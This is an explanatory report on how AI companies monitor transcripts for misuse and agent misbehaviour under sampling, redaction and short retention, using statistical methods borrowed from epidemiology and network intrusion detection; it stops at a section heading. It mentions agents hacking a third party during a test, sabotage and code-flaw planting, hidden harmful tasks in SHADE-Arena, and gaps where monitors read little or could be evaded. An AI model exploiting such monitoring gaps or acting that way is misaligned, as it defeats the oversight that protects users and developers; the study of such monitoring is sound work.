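# Detecting AI misuse and misbehaviour from sampled, redacted and short-lived records

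## What safety monitors read and what is withheld from them

Companies that run large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, look for harm in records of what people asked the models and what the models did. The basic record is the transcript, which contains the prompts, outputs and tool calls (commands the model sends to other software) from one session, plus the model's written reasoning if the company keeps it. A monitor scores transcripts for harm. It can be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), a general language model instructed to look for harm, or a person. Monitors rarely get the whole record, because companies leave some of it unread to save money and delete or hide other parts to meet customers' demands for privacy. Each of these gaps makes harm harder to detect, and the effect is much larger for some kinds of harm than for others.

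Monitors look for two different things. Misuse is harm that the person using the model is after. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a case from August 2026: OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that had used the chatbot for romance fraud and fake investments. Misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised action by the model that its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example, the "Hugging Face incident", in which AI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of a third party. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools.)

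The user of a misbehaving agent usually wants to know what it did and can help check it, whereas a scammer will not tell OpenAI what the scam is. When OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent in ChatGPT, the user can often read the findings, compare them with the original instructions and decide whether to let the agent continue. Limited records weaken this check too. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, when the company stores no content, it cannot always give a detailed explanation, and the user then cannot resume the chat.

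### One transcript, from request to enforcement

Suppose a business has built an application on an OpenAI model rented through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and someone keeps using the application to ask for harmful material. According to Microsoft's documentation, a classifier checks the prompt and the model's answer for set categories of harm and assigns a severity level. Another program scores the customer's wider pattern of use, based on how often harmful content turns up, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) raise the score.

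After a high score, Microsoft may take a sample of the suspect prompts and outputs for a second check. By default, another AI model does this check, and the monitoring system keeps no copy of what the model reads. If the automated check is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, authorised employees review the content. They need a manager's approval for access and can open only content that the system has already flagged or tied to a suspicious pattern. Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse, it emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. It can end the customer's access if the abuse is severe or repeated.

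Google runs a similar sequence for its Gemini models. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists penalties that escalate from an email to temporary limits, then suspension, then account closure, with a link for appealing a suspension or closure.

Such a pipeline depends heavily on the first automated score. Later checks can clear an innocent customer, but they cannot catch a harmful transcript that the classifier passed as harmless and no pattern score flagged, because nobody opens it.

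### Blocking now and looking later

Azure's content filters work while the model is producing its answer, so they can stop harmful text before it goes out. They need only the current request and its context, which Microsoft can delete moments later. Microsoft's abuse monitoring is a separate system that looks for recurring behaviour. It can compare requests from different days or accounts only if some record of the earlier ones has been kept.

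OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a misbehaviour monitor that inspects the model's reasoning and actions "in real time" and intervenes in severe cases. But according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor runs alongside the agent, so a deletion or a transfer of sensitive data may be complete before any alarm, and stopping the agent does not undo it. The monitor can also misread legitimate work, so a flag is only a reason to investigate.

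What this monitor can do depends on how a developer's software sends requests to the model. OpenAI offers several APIs, or interfaces, for this. In the Responses API, the monitor can stop a conversation if the developer uses certain methods of carrying context from one call to the next. Without those methods, it can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation. The monitor does not cover requests through the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks do.

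### How records get thinner

Sampling means that a monitor reads only some of the transcripts, actions or accounts, and the sampling rate is the share it reads. Providers sample to limit their own costs. OpenAI put its new monitor on all tool-using traffic from outside users of Astra and reports a "significant compute cost". Sampling can also happen late in the process. At Microsoft, filters check all the traffic, but reviewers may see only a sample of what looked suspicious.

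Redaction means removing, masking or replacing parts of a transcript before the monitor or reviewer sees it. Providers use it to limit what they hold about identifiable people, sometimes in exchange for holding the text longer. If a consumer lets Anthropic train on their chats, for example, the company may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

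The retention window is how long a provider keeps a transcript before deleting it. The shortest option is zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. Much of the demand for ZDR comes from regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* draws on talks with more than 100 companies, including large banks, and explains why they object to leaving data with an AI provider. For each additional company that holds their data, they have to notify their own customers and change contracts, as well as follow internal rules for storage and audit.

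Many of the same companies ask for no human access, meaning the provider's software may read a transcript but its staff may not. Rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers and drug-safety reports, so law firms and drug makers want any reviewer to be their own trained employee. Anthropic acknowledges that human review is useful for "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review and the storage that supports it, and warns that detection "may be less accurate" as a result, but doesn't quantify the loss. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, both announced in 2026, are attempts to look for patterns by machine within such limits.

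Aggregation hides individual transcripts and leaves only counts, clusters or trends across many users. It suits research and publication, where a total may be all the reader needs and showing the underlying chats would expose people. But it can leave very little to analyse. OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Outsiders cannot work out from that total how many dangerous conversations took place or what share of them OpenAI found.

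These losses are independent of one another. A provider can check every request and keep no records, in which case nobody can go back to any harmful ones it missed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary arrangement close to this, in which some business customers use the company's Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR) while real-time classifiers still check all their traffic. A provider could also keep every transcript for a year but read only one in a thousand. A given harmful transcript would then have a 99.9% chance of going unread, but investigators could still find it if a victim came forward with a name.

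Google Cloud, which sells access to models from several companies, applies different logging and review terms to different models. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier has raised suspicion, keeps them for up to 90 days and lets authorised staff read them. For a group of powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. For a version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review. Google regards this last arrangement as meeting zero data retention (ZDR) standards, so the term can cover logs that the provider's staff are not allowed to read as well as cases where no log exists.

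### The usual terms in late 2026

Providers commonly keep business and developer traffic for about 30 days by default. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, though approved customers can have their content excluded through ZDR or "Modified Abuse Monitoring". OpenAI can withdraw this exemption from a specific customer for specific models after written notice, and even when a customer is exempt, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. Anthropic deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days unless the customer has ZDR or other terms apply. If its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Since June 2026, it has also required 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for most customers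 who otherwise have ZDR, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Google keeps Gemini API content for 55 days. OpenAI has never offered ZDR to ordinary consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic removes consumers' deleted chats from its storage within 30 days.

When flagged content is kept longer than other content, the first classifier determines which records will still exist next year, as well as which ones reviewers see this week.

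### Counting hits and misses

Four numbers measure how well a monitor performs on the transcripts it reads. In an invented example, 100 of one million transcripts are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, here 1,000 of 999,900, or about 0.1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 90 of 1,090, or about 8%.

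When harmful transcripts are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it catches nine in ten harmful transcripts and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless ones. If only 10 of a million transcripts were harmful, fewer than 1% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

This is the reason for a second check. Suppose the second reviewer upholds 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones. Then 81 correct flags and 50 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 62%. The pipeline's recall falls from 90% to 81% because the reviewer wrongly clears nine harmful transcripts. A customer who rules out human review may lose some of that gain in precision, and the provider then has to either accept more false alarms or set a stricter threshold and miss more harm.

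Serious harm seems to be rare in real traffic, though the evidence is indirect. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used a system to monitor its own internal coding agents. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, which is at most about one in ten thousand. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. These figures count only flags, so to get a base rate, OpenAI would also need to know how many flags were wrong and how many cases the monitor missed.

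### Detection of what?

Detection power is the probability that the monitoring in place flags a given harmful event or campaign. It depends on the monitor's recall and on what the monitor cannot read. In the same set of records, it can be high for one target and close to zero for another.

Suppose a company reads a random 1% of its transcripts with a monitor whose recall is 90%. The chance of flagging a single request for help with a poison is 0.9%. If one account makes 200 such requests, the chance of at least one flag is about 84%, provided the monitor's misses are independent. The overall rate of harm is even easier to measure when harm is common. If one transcript in a hundred is harmful, a 1% sample of a million transcripts contains about 100 harmful ones, and careful reviewers could estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, though they would learn almost nothing about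 who was responsible for the roughly 9,900 harmful transcripts outside the sample.

A campaign is a set of sessions, from one or more accounts, that serve one harmful aim. For campaigns, the table of counts can mislead because it assumes that each transcript is either harmful or harmless. OpenAI assesses the risk of cyber misuse "at the operation and campaign level" because a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into something harmful. A monitor could therefore judge every transcript correctly and still miss the campaign. Finding the campaign requires a linking key, which is a stable identifier, such as a pseudonym, that shows which sessions belong together.

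Offenders don't correspond one-to-one with campaigns or accounts. Several people can work on one campaign, and a banned scammer can return under a new name, which is presumably why OpenAI blocked new registrations from the Poipet group as well as banning its accounts. One account may also cover many people. Azure's pattern score applies to Microsoft's customer, and if that customer is a company with thousands of users, one persistent offender may barely change the score.

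What monitoring should detect depends on the harm. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so each image matters and checking a sample is not enough. For romance fraud, the useful target is the group behind the accounts, and a provider can miss most of the messages if it catches enough of them to find the group. A team checking whether a new safeguard has reduced scam requests needs only the overall rate before and after the change, not the names of the users.

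## What a sample can show about rare events

The company in the poison example read 1% of its transcripts, which gave it a 0.9% chance of flagging a given request and an 84% chance of flagging at least one of 200. Both figures come from a formula that epidemiologists use to decide how many animals to test before they call a herd free of disease. Epidemiologists have already worked through many of the difficulties that AI companies face.

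### The chance of catching at least one

A monitor flags a harmful transcript only if it reads the transcript and then recognises the harm. With a sampling rate of s and a recall of r, the chance of both is sr, and the chance of a miss is 1 − sr. A campaign of k harmful transcripts goes unnoticed if the monitor misses every one of them, which happens with probability (1 − sr)^k. The chance of at least one flag is therefore:

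1 − (1 − sr)^k

For a monitor with a recall of 80%, the formula gives these chances:

| Sampling rate | 1 harmful transcript | 40 harmful transcripts | 400 harmful transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 3% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 27% | 96% |
| 10% | 8% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching a campaign depends almost entirely on the product srk, the expected number of correct flags, so a campaign ten times larger raises that chance about as much as sampling ten times more. The chance roughly equals srk when srk is far below 1, and is about 95% when srk reaches 3. At a 1% sampling rate, reaching 3 takes about 375 harmful transcripts.

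The formula holds only if each transcript is sampled independently and the monitor's misses are unrelated to one another. A provider that samples whole accounts deliberately breaks the first condition. The second is doubtful for campaigns, because people working towards one aim tend to write similar prompts, and a monitor that misses one may miss them all. Such correlated misses mainly reduce detection for providers that already read a large share of transcripts. In the extreme case, a monitor might recognise every transcript in 80% of campaigns and none in the other 20%. Its average recall would still be 80%, but at a sampling rate of 10%, its chance of catching a 40-transcript campaign would be 79% instead of 96%, and reading everything would only raise that to 80%. At a sampling rate of 1%, the chance would only fall from 27% to 26%, because most misses at that rate come from transcripts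 that nobody read.

Reviewers who draw a fixed number of cases from a small group need a slightly different calculation. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the exact formula and applies it to a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. Inspectors who tested 50 of the animals with a perfect test would find at least one infected animal 87.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% by the simple formula. The difference is negligible with millions of transcripts.

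### Eight real cases among ten thousand flags

Suppose a provider handles 10 million transcripts a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the provider runs the monitor on every transcript, it produces 8 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Precision is 0.08%, so reviewers open about 1,250 flags for each harmful transcript they find.

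If only a random 1% of the transcripts are read, the monitor produces about 100 false flags a day and, on average, 0.08 correct ones, so the queue is shorter but precision is still 0.08%. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the work falls from about 830 hours a day to about 8, which one person could do. That person would find a real case about every 12 or 13 days.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in network security. The paper's example is a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that recognised all 20 of those records would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall fell to 70%, 58% of alarms would still be real.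 With full recall but a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than misses do, and expected security staff to soon learn to ignore a system that raised too many. The traffic figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of them. Harmful transcripts in the AI example are 20 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusive records, so the false-positive rate would have to be below one in a million for half of the flags to be correct.

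It is hard even to establish that a monitor is that accurate. *The First Positive* examines a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 uses, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive result is correct if the true false-positive rate is zero, but only 4.9% are correct if it is 1 in 13,000. The share of sick people the test detects matters much less, because cutting it from 100% to 90% only lowers the 4.9% to 4.5%. Similarly, an AI company could test its monitor on 13,000 harmless transcripts, see no false flags, and still get about 770 false flags a day from 10 million daily transcripts.

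### When the sample comes back clean

When a provider reads a sample and confirms no harm, it can still estimate an upper limit on the rate of harm. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) published what is now known as the rule of three, which says that if none of n cases shows an event, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the derivation to surgeons. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit, which is very close to 3/n for n above 30.

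Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the reports included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series.

A monitor also misses some of the harm in the transcripts it reads, so the limit has to be divided by recall, giving 3/(nr). Suppose the provider with 10 million transcripts a day reads 100,000 of them and confirms no harm. With a recall of 80%, the upper limit is 3.75 harmful transcripts per 100,000, or 375 a day across all traffic, the same figure as before. If there were more than 375, a 1% sample would have a better than 95% chance of catching at least one, so a clean day would be surprising. With the actual 10 harmful transcripts a day, 92% of days would be clean. Thirty consecutive clean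 days would lower the limit to about 12 a day, provided that the rate of harm stayed steady and recall was 80%. If recall was only 40%, the limits would double.

"Clean" has to mean that reviewers confirmed no harm, because the monitor would still raise about 100 false flags in a sample of that size. Programmes that look for disease in cattle also need to confirm positive results. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that analysts usually assume no false positives, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Without confirmatory tests, that assumption may be unreasonable. An AI provider may have the same problem when customers forbid human review of their transcripts.

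This arithmetic is best done before collecting the sample. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* describes a survey of 1,248 stored animal samples from Thailand and uses both the rule of three and the at-least-one formula to judge how much a negative result would mean. If 0.5% of the animals carried the virus, a perfect test would almost certainly find at least one positive sample. If 0.1% did, the chance would be 71%. A provider can use the same method to decide how many transcripts it must read for a clean result to be informative.

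OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents over tens of millions of runs, and no genuine conversation reached the highest severity level. If there were at least 10 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 such alerts per 10 million. This limit covers only behaviour that the monitor would recognise as severe. According to IT Brief UK, one check for missed cases found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. How much this shows depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the monitor could still have been missing up to 10% of such cases, and incidents that employees notice may be easier to spot than the rest.

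One confirmed case also leaves the daily total uncertain. If the provider's sample of 100,000 contained exactly one confirmed harmful transcript, the best estimate would be 125 a day, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 700. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, which gives guidance on animal-disease surveillance in the European Union, describes a related limit of tests designed around a threshold. Officials can conclude with known confidence that the disease is rarer than the threshold if every test is negative, but they cannot conclude that it is more common if one is positive.

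*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Suppose a company has read 100,000 transcripts from an old product and 1,000 from a new one, all harmless. The limit for the new product is 100 times higher, so ranking products by these limits would make the new one look far riskier only because the company had read fewer of its transcripts. The paper recommends starting from an explicit estimate based on other evidence, such as the rate of harm in similar products, and updating it with the sample: "It is better to be candid than conservative". That works well when comparable products exist. But there may be nothing comparable for a new kind of misbehaviour, and people who misuse models can change their methods once a company acts against them, so the rule of three is still useful for stating what the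 data cannot rule out.

When a sample contains no harmful cases, another option is to estimate how likely each case was to turn out harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to tests that developers run before releasing a model. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt. They took the ten riskiest prompts, fitted a line relating each prompt's (transformed) risk to how rare such risky prompts were, and extended the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

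The researchers' method works only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts that users will send. It also relies on so few prompts that its forecast can change depending on the particular test set. Because it predicts how the model will respond to harmful requests, it cannot replace transcripts as evidence of how many people are making them.

### Measuring a rate and finding offenders

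The accuracy of an estimated rate depends mainly on how many harmful cases the sample contains. A random sample needs about 384 harmful cases to give a 95% interval of plus or minus a tenth of the rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the checks made no mistakes, measuring such a rate this accurately would take a random sample of about 256,000 users, however many users ChatGPT had. For a harm found in one transcript in a million, it would take 384 million transcripts, which is more than a month of all traffic in the 10-million-a-day example.

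The chance of catching a particular offender depends instead on the share of transcripts the monitor reads. If the provider's traffic grows tenfold while it still reads 100,000 transcripts a day, it can measure a common harm as well as before, but its chance of flagging any given harmful transcript falls from 0.8% to 0.08%.

A large sample doesn't remove the monitor's own errors, though, and for rare harms those can be larger than the sampling error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If θ is the true rate and the labeller has recall r and false-positive rate f, the measured rate is rθ + f(1 − θ). When 0.1% of views are violating, a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%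 reports about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, here a tenth, but the proportion by which false positives inflate it grows without limit as the harm gets rarer.

Pinterest can correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from medical screening that subtracts f from the measured rate and divides the result by r − f. For very rare harms, f must be known with almost impossible precision. In the example with 10 harmful transcripts a day, if the provider believes its false-positive rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.101%, the corrected estimate would be about 135 a day instead of 10. When harms are that rare, it makes more sense to have people check the flags.

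Human judgements also vary. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. It warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved, and that small differences in measurement could have a large effect on such low rates.

A sample also provides less information when its cases resemble each other than when they are unrelated. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a standard correction, the design effect, which equals 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of cases taken from each group and ρ measures how alike they are. One of its examples is a survey of whether households still use a donated stove, covering all 75 households in each of 96 chosen villages. With ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 15.8, so the 7,200 households provide only about as much information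 as 456 unrelated ones. Transcripts from one account can also resemble each other, so 100 transcripts from a single busy account reveal less about overall misuse than 100 from different accounts.

### Reading the riskiest transcripts more often

A provider can do much better than random sampling if it can guess, with little compute, which transcripts are harmful. In risk-weighted sampling, a small classifier scores every transcript, and a monitor that needs more compute checks a large share of the high-scoring ones and a small random share of the rest. Microsoft's filters already assign severity levels across all of Azure's traffic by default, so scoring every transcript is realistic.

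This example uses the same 10 million transcripts, 10 of them harmful, and the same budget of 100,000 readings a day, but now the monitor reads the 50,000 highest-scoring transcripts and 50,000 chosen at random from the remaining 9.95 million. Suppose the ranking score puts 7 of the 10 harmful transcripts in the top group. Suppose also that the monitor's false-positive rate is 1% in the top group and 0.1% elsewhere, since harmless transcripts with high scores probably look more like harmful ones.

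| Per day | Random 1% | Risk-weighted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcripts read | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct flags | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| False flags | 100 | 550 |
| Precision | 0.08% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the estimated number of harmful transcripts | 35 | 27 |

The monitor now catches about 70 times as much harm for the same amount of reading. Precision also improves, but reviewers have to clear more false flags in total.

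The rate of harm in this sample would overstate the overall rate, because half of the readings went to the riskiest 0.5% of transcripts. The provider can remove this bias by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A harmful transcript from the top group counts once, because the monitor was certain to read it. A harmful transcript from the rest counts 199 times, because the monitor read a random 1 in 199 of them. The provider then divides the total by the recall of 80% to account for harm that the monitor read but failed to recognise.

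On most days, the monitor flags nothing harmful in the random remainder and the estimate is around 7. On about one day in 83, it flags a harmful transcript there, which adds about 249 to the estimate. The average over many days is 10, which is correct, but the estimate for any single day is poor. This is why the last row of the table improves so little. Most of the uncertainty comes from harm that the score missed, and the provider now uses only half of its readings to look for it. If the monitor flags nothing in the random remainder, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 750 harmful transcripts a day in that group, twice the limit from the ordinary random sample.

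If a provider dropped the random remainder and read only high-scoring transcripts, it would catch slightly more harm but never learn about the other three harmful transcripts. If people then found ways to keep their scores low, the provider would see less harm in its figures while the real amount stayed the same or grew.

Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method and has run it daily for over a year. As Dobi and colleagues explain, each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant added to the score ensures that every item can be chosen. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median, so new material can still be sampled. In three policy areas, samples drawn by both risk and views contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest uses the labels only to measure rates, not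 to act against anyone. An AI provider would probably want to act on the harm it confirmed, and could do so without biasing that day's estimate as long as it recorded each transcript's chance of selection.

Weighting a sample too heavily towards high risk scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding the risk score to the sampling weights narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size (the equivalent number of equally weighted items) was only 8% of the actual one. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score did, because a few low-scoring items had enormous weights in the estimate. Making the score much less able to separate violations from harmless items did less damage, widening the interval by 63% but leaving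 the average estimate within 0.3% of the truth.

A different approach uses the scores in the estimate itself. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) starts with a classifier's scores for all content and correct labels for a small part of it. It estimates how likely an item with a given score is to break the rules, then applies that relationship to all the content to calculate a violation rate and an upper limit. This draws some information from every item, but the result depends on getting the relationship right for low scores, where nearly all items sit and labelled violations are scarcest. By contrast, when the estimate uses inverse weights, a bad score makes it noisier but doesn't bias it.

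How much to read also depends on how much harm a missed case would do. Meletis and colleagues describe a way to set the level of disease surveillance by adding its cost to the expected cost of the infections it would miss. In the AI example, if each reading by the monitor costs one cent, finding a harmful transcript costs about $90 in the high-scoring group and about $41,000 in the remainder, excluding what reviewers are paid to clear the false flags. A provider is unlikely to pay that much to catch one more spammer, but might do so to catch someone planning a poisoning.

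## Sampled monitoring of network traffic and AI agents

Internet providers sampled their traffic long before AI companies did, because routers on a busy link lack the resources to record all of it. In 2006, two groups of researchers measured how many attacks sampling hides. Both started with detailed records of real traffic, discarded most of the data in a controlled way and checked how visible the attacks still were.

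Their results depend on the difference between packets and flows. A packet is a small piece of data, and a flow is the series of packets that makes up one connection, such as the download of a web page. A packet roughly corresponds to one action by an AI agent, and a flow to the agent's whole session.

### Attacks made of small flows

*Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, by Mai, Chuah and colleagues, tested detectors on 17 hours of traffic from the backbone of a large internet provider. The first detector looked for surges in the number of new flows, which can mean someone is flooding a target with traffic. It found 21 surges in the full recording. The researchers then ran it on samples of one packet in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000.

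They also tried three methods that work on flows, each adjusted to keep as many flows as packet sampling did. Random flow sampling gives every flow the same chance of selection. Smart sampling and sample-and-hold favour large flows, because network operators use them to find who takes up the most capacity.

| | 1 in 10 packets | 1 in 100 packets | 1 in 1,000 packets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of flows kept | 37% | 8% | 1.5% |
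| Surges found by random packet sampling | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Surges found by random flow sampling | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Surges found by smart sampling | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Surges found by sample-and-hold | 18 | 2 | 1 |

No method raised a false alarm in this test. The benchmark was the detector's own result on the full recording, so the table shows what sampling lost, not how many real attacks the detector would catch.

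Most of the surges consisted of small flows, which packet sampling tends to miss entirely. When one packet in 100 is sampled, the at-least-one formula gives a flow of 500 packets a 99% chance of leaving a trace, but a flow of one packet only a 1% chance. The operator can still estimate the total amount of data by multiplying the sampled amount by 100, but the number of flows is harder to estimate because the right multiplier depends on how large the missing flows were.

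Keeping more data doesn't necessarily help. On a second link, at the setting equivalent to sampling one packet in 100, smart sampling kept 63% of all packets but only 1.3% of single-packet connection attempts. Random flow sampling kept 7% of each.

Those single-packet attempts are typical of port scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses or services to find a way in. One scan detector that Mai and colleagues tested treats a flow with only an opening packet as a failed connection, and flags any source with too many failures. On the full traffic, it found 79.6% of the known scanners. When one packet in 10 was sampled, it found about 81%, but false alarms tripled. When one in 500 was sampled, it found only 45.6%.

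The false alarms came from ordinary connections that were only partly sampled. If the opening packet is the only one sampled, a normal connection looks like a failed one. Random flow sampling avoids this by keeping or dropping each connection whole. Its success rate fell by only about 15% at the setting equivalent to one packet in 500, and its false alarms fell too. But it needs far more memory and processing, because the router has to sort every packet into a flow before choosing which flows to keep. Mai and colleagues expected these requirements to prevent its wide use.

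A monitor that reads isolated actions by an AI agent could also mistake a legitimate action for misbehaviour. A command to delete a folder may look like sabotage if the monitor hasn't seen the user's request to delete it.

### Why entropy lasts longer

In *Impact of packet sampling on anomaly detection metrics*, Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues (2006) studied records from the outbreak of the Blaster worm, a program that spread by scanning for vulnerable computers. They simulated packet sampling at lower and lower rates and compared several ways of measuring the outbreak. Sampling badly distorted flow counts, but entropy still revealed the worm at low sampling rates.

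Entropy measures how evenly traffic is spread over a set of categories, such as the port numbers that show which service a packet is meant for. If p is the share of packets going to a given port, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the ports. When packets are spread evenly over eight ports, entropy is 3 bits. If a worm then sends as many packets to a ninth port as the other eight receive combined, entropy falls to 2.5 bits. If the operator keeps only one packet in 100, every port loses about 99% of its packets but the shares hardly change, so the fall in entropy is still visible.

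This method works only if the sample is large enough to estimate the shares and the attack is large enough to change them. An AI company could probably use it to notice a surge in similar requests that changes the mix of its traffic, but it would be no use for finding 10 harmful transcripts among 10 million.

Later work on sampled traffic has also found losses at much higher sampling rates. *Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* tested Snort, a program that checks traffic for signs of known attacks, and found that its performance dropped considerably even when it received one packet in five. At this rate, an attack pattern contained in one packet has a 20% chance of being sampled, and a pattern spread over three packets has a 0.8% chance of being sampled in full.

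Adapting which flows are sampled can recover some of the loss. *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC's DDoS Detection* describes an adaptive method by Bartos and colleagues that limits the damage to an anomaly detector. But the paper notes that assembling flows is already complex, and that the software doing so often receives traffic that routers have already sampled by packet. In that case, the small flows are lost before the adaptive method can select them.

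### How Anthropic samples its employees' AI agents

Anthropic faces a similar choice when it monitors the agents its employees use for misbehaviour, such as tampering with safety research or planting flaws in code. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses these risks for Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers, and gives the sampling rates.

Two monitors, both prompted Claude models, read the records after the fact. One reads only the monitored model's outputs, including its written reasoning, while the other also reads the prompts. How much they read depends on whether the traffic comes from a common agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

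| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Common agent scaffolds, with written reasoning | Outputs | 100% |
| Other tool-using traffic, with written reasoning | Outputs | 5% |
| Actions in common agent scaffolds | Prompts and outputs | 25% |
| Other tool-using traffic | Prompts and outputs | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompts and outputs | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. These rates apply to most but not all employees. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next risk report, says the rates had not changed by August, though a newer Claude model had taken over reading prompts and outputs together. The blogger adds that coverage at the lowest rate was inconsistent.

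On most test sets, the monitors flagged a large majority of the harmful text they were given. The outputs-only monitor flagged 72% of invented passages of reasoning about harmful actions and 96% of a set of stealthy conversations from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which models try to complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The monitor that also receives prompts flagged 94% to 97% of SHADE-Arena attempts, every transcript in a synthetic set of dangerous or scheming behaviour, and 87% on a harder benchmark.

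There is much less evidence from real use. Anthropic had seven internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk, and the monitor flagged five. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 29% to 96%. A tester from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found one strategy that the monitor almost never caught. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to use such strategies without being told about them, so the test results may be a fair guide for that model but not for one that knows about these strategies.

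### What the second stage removes

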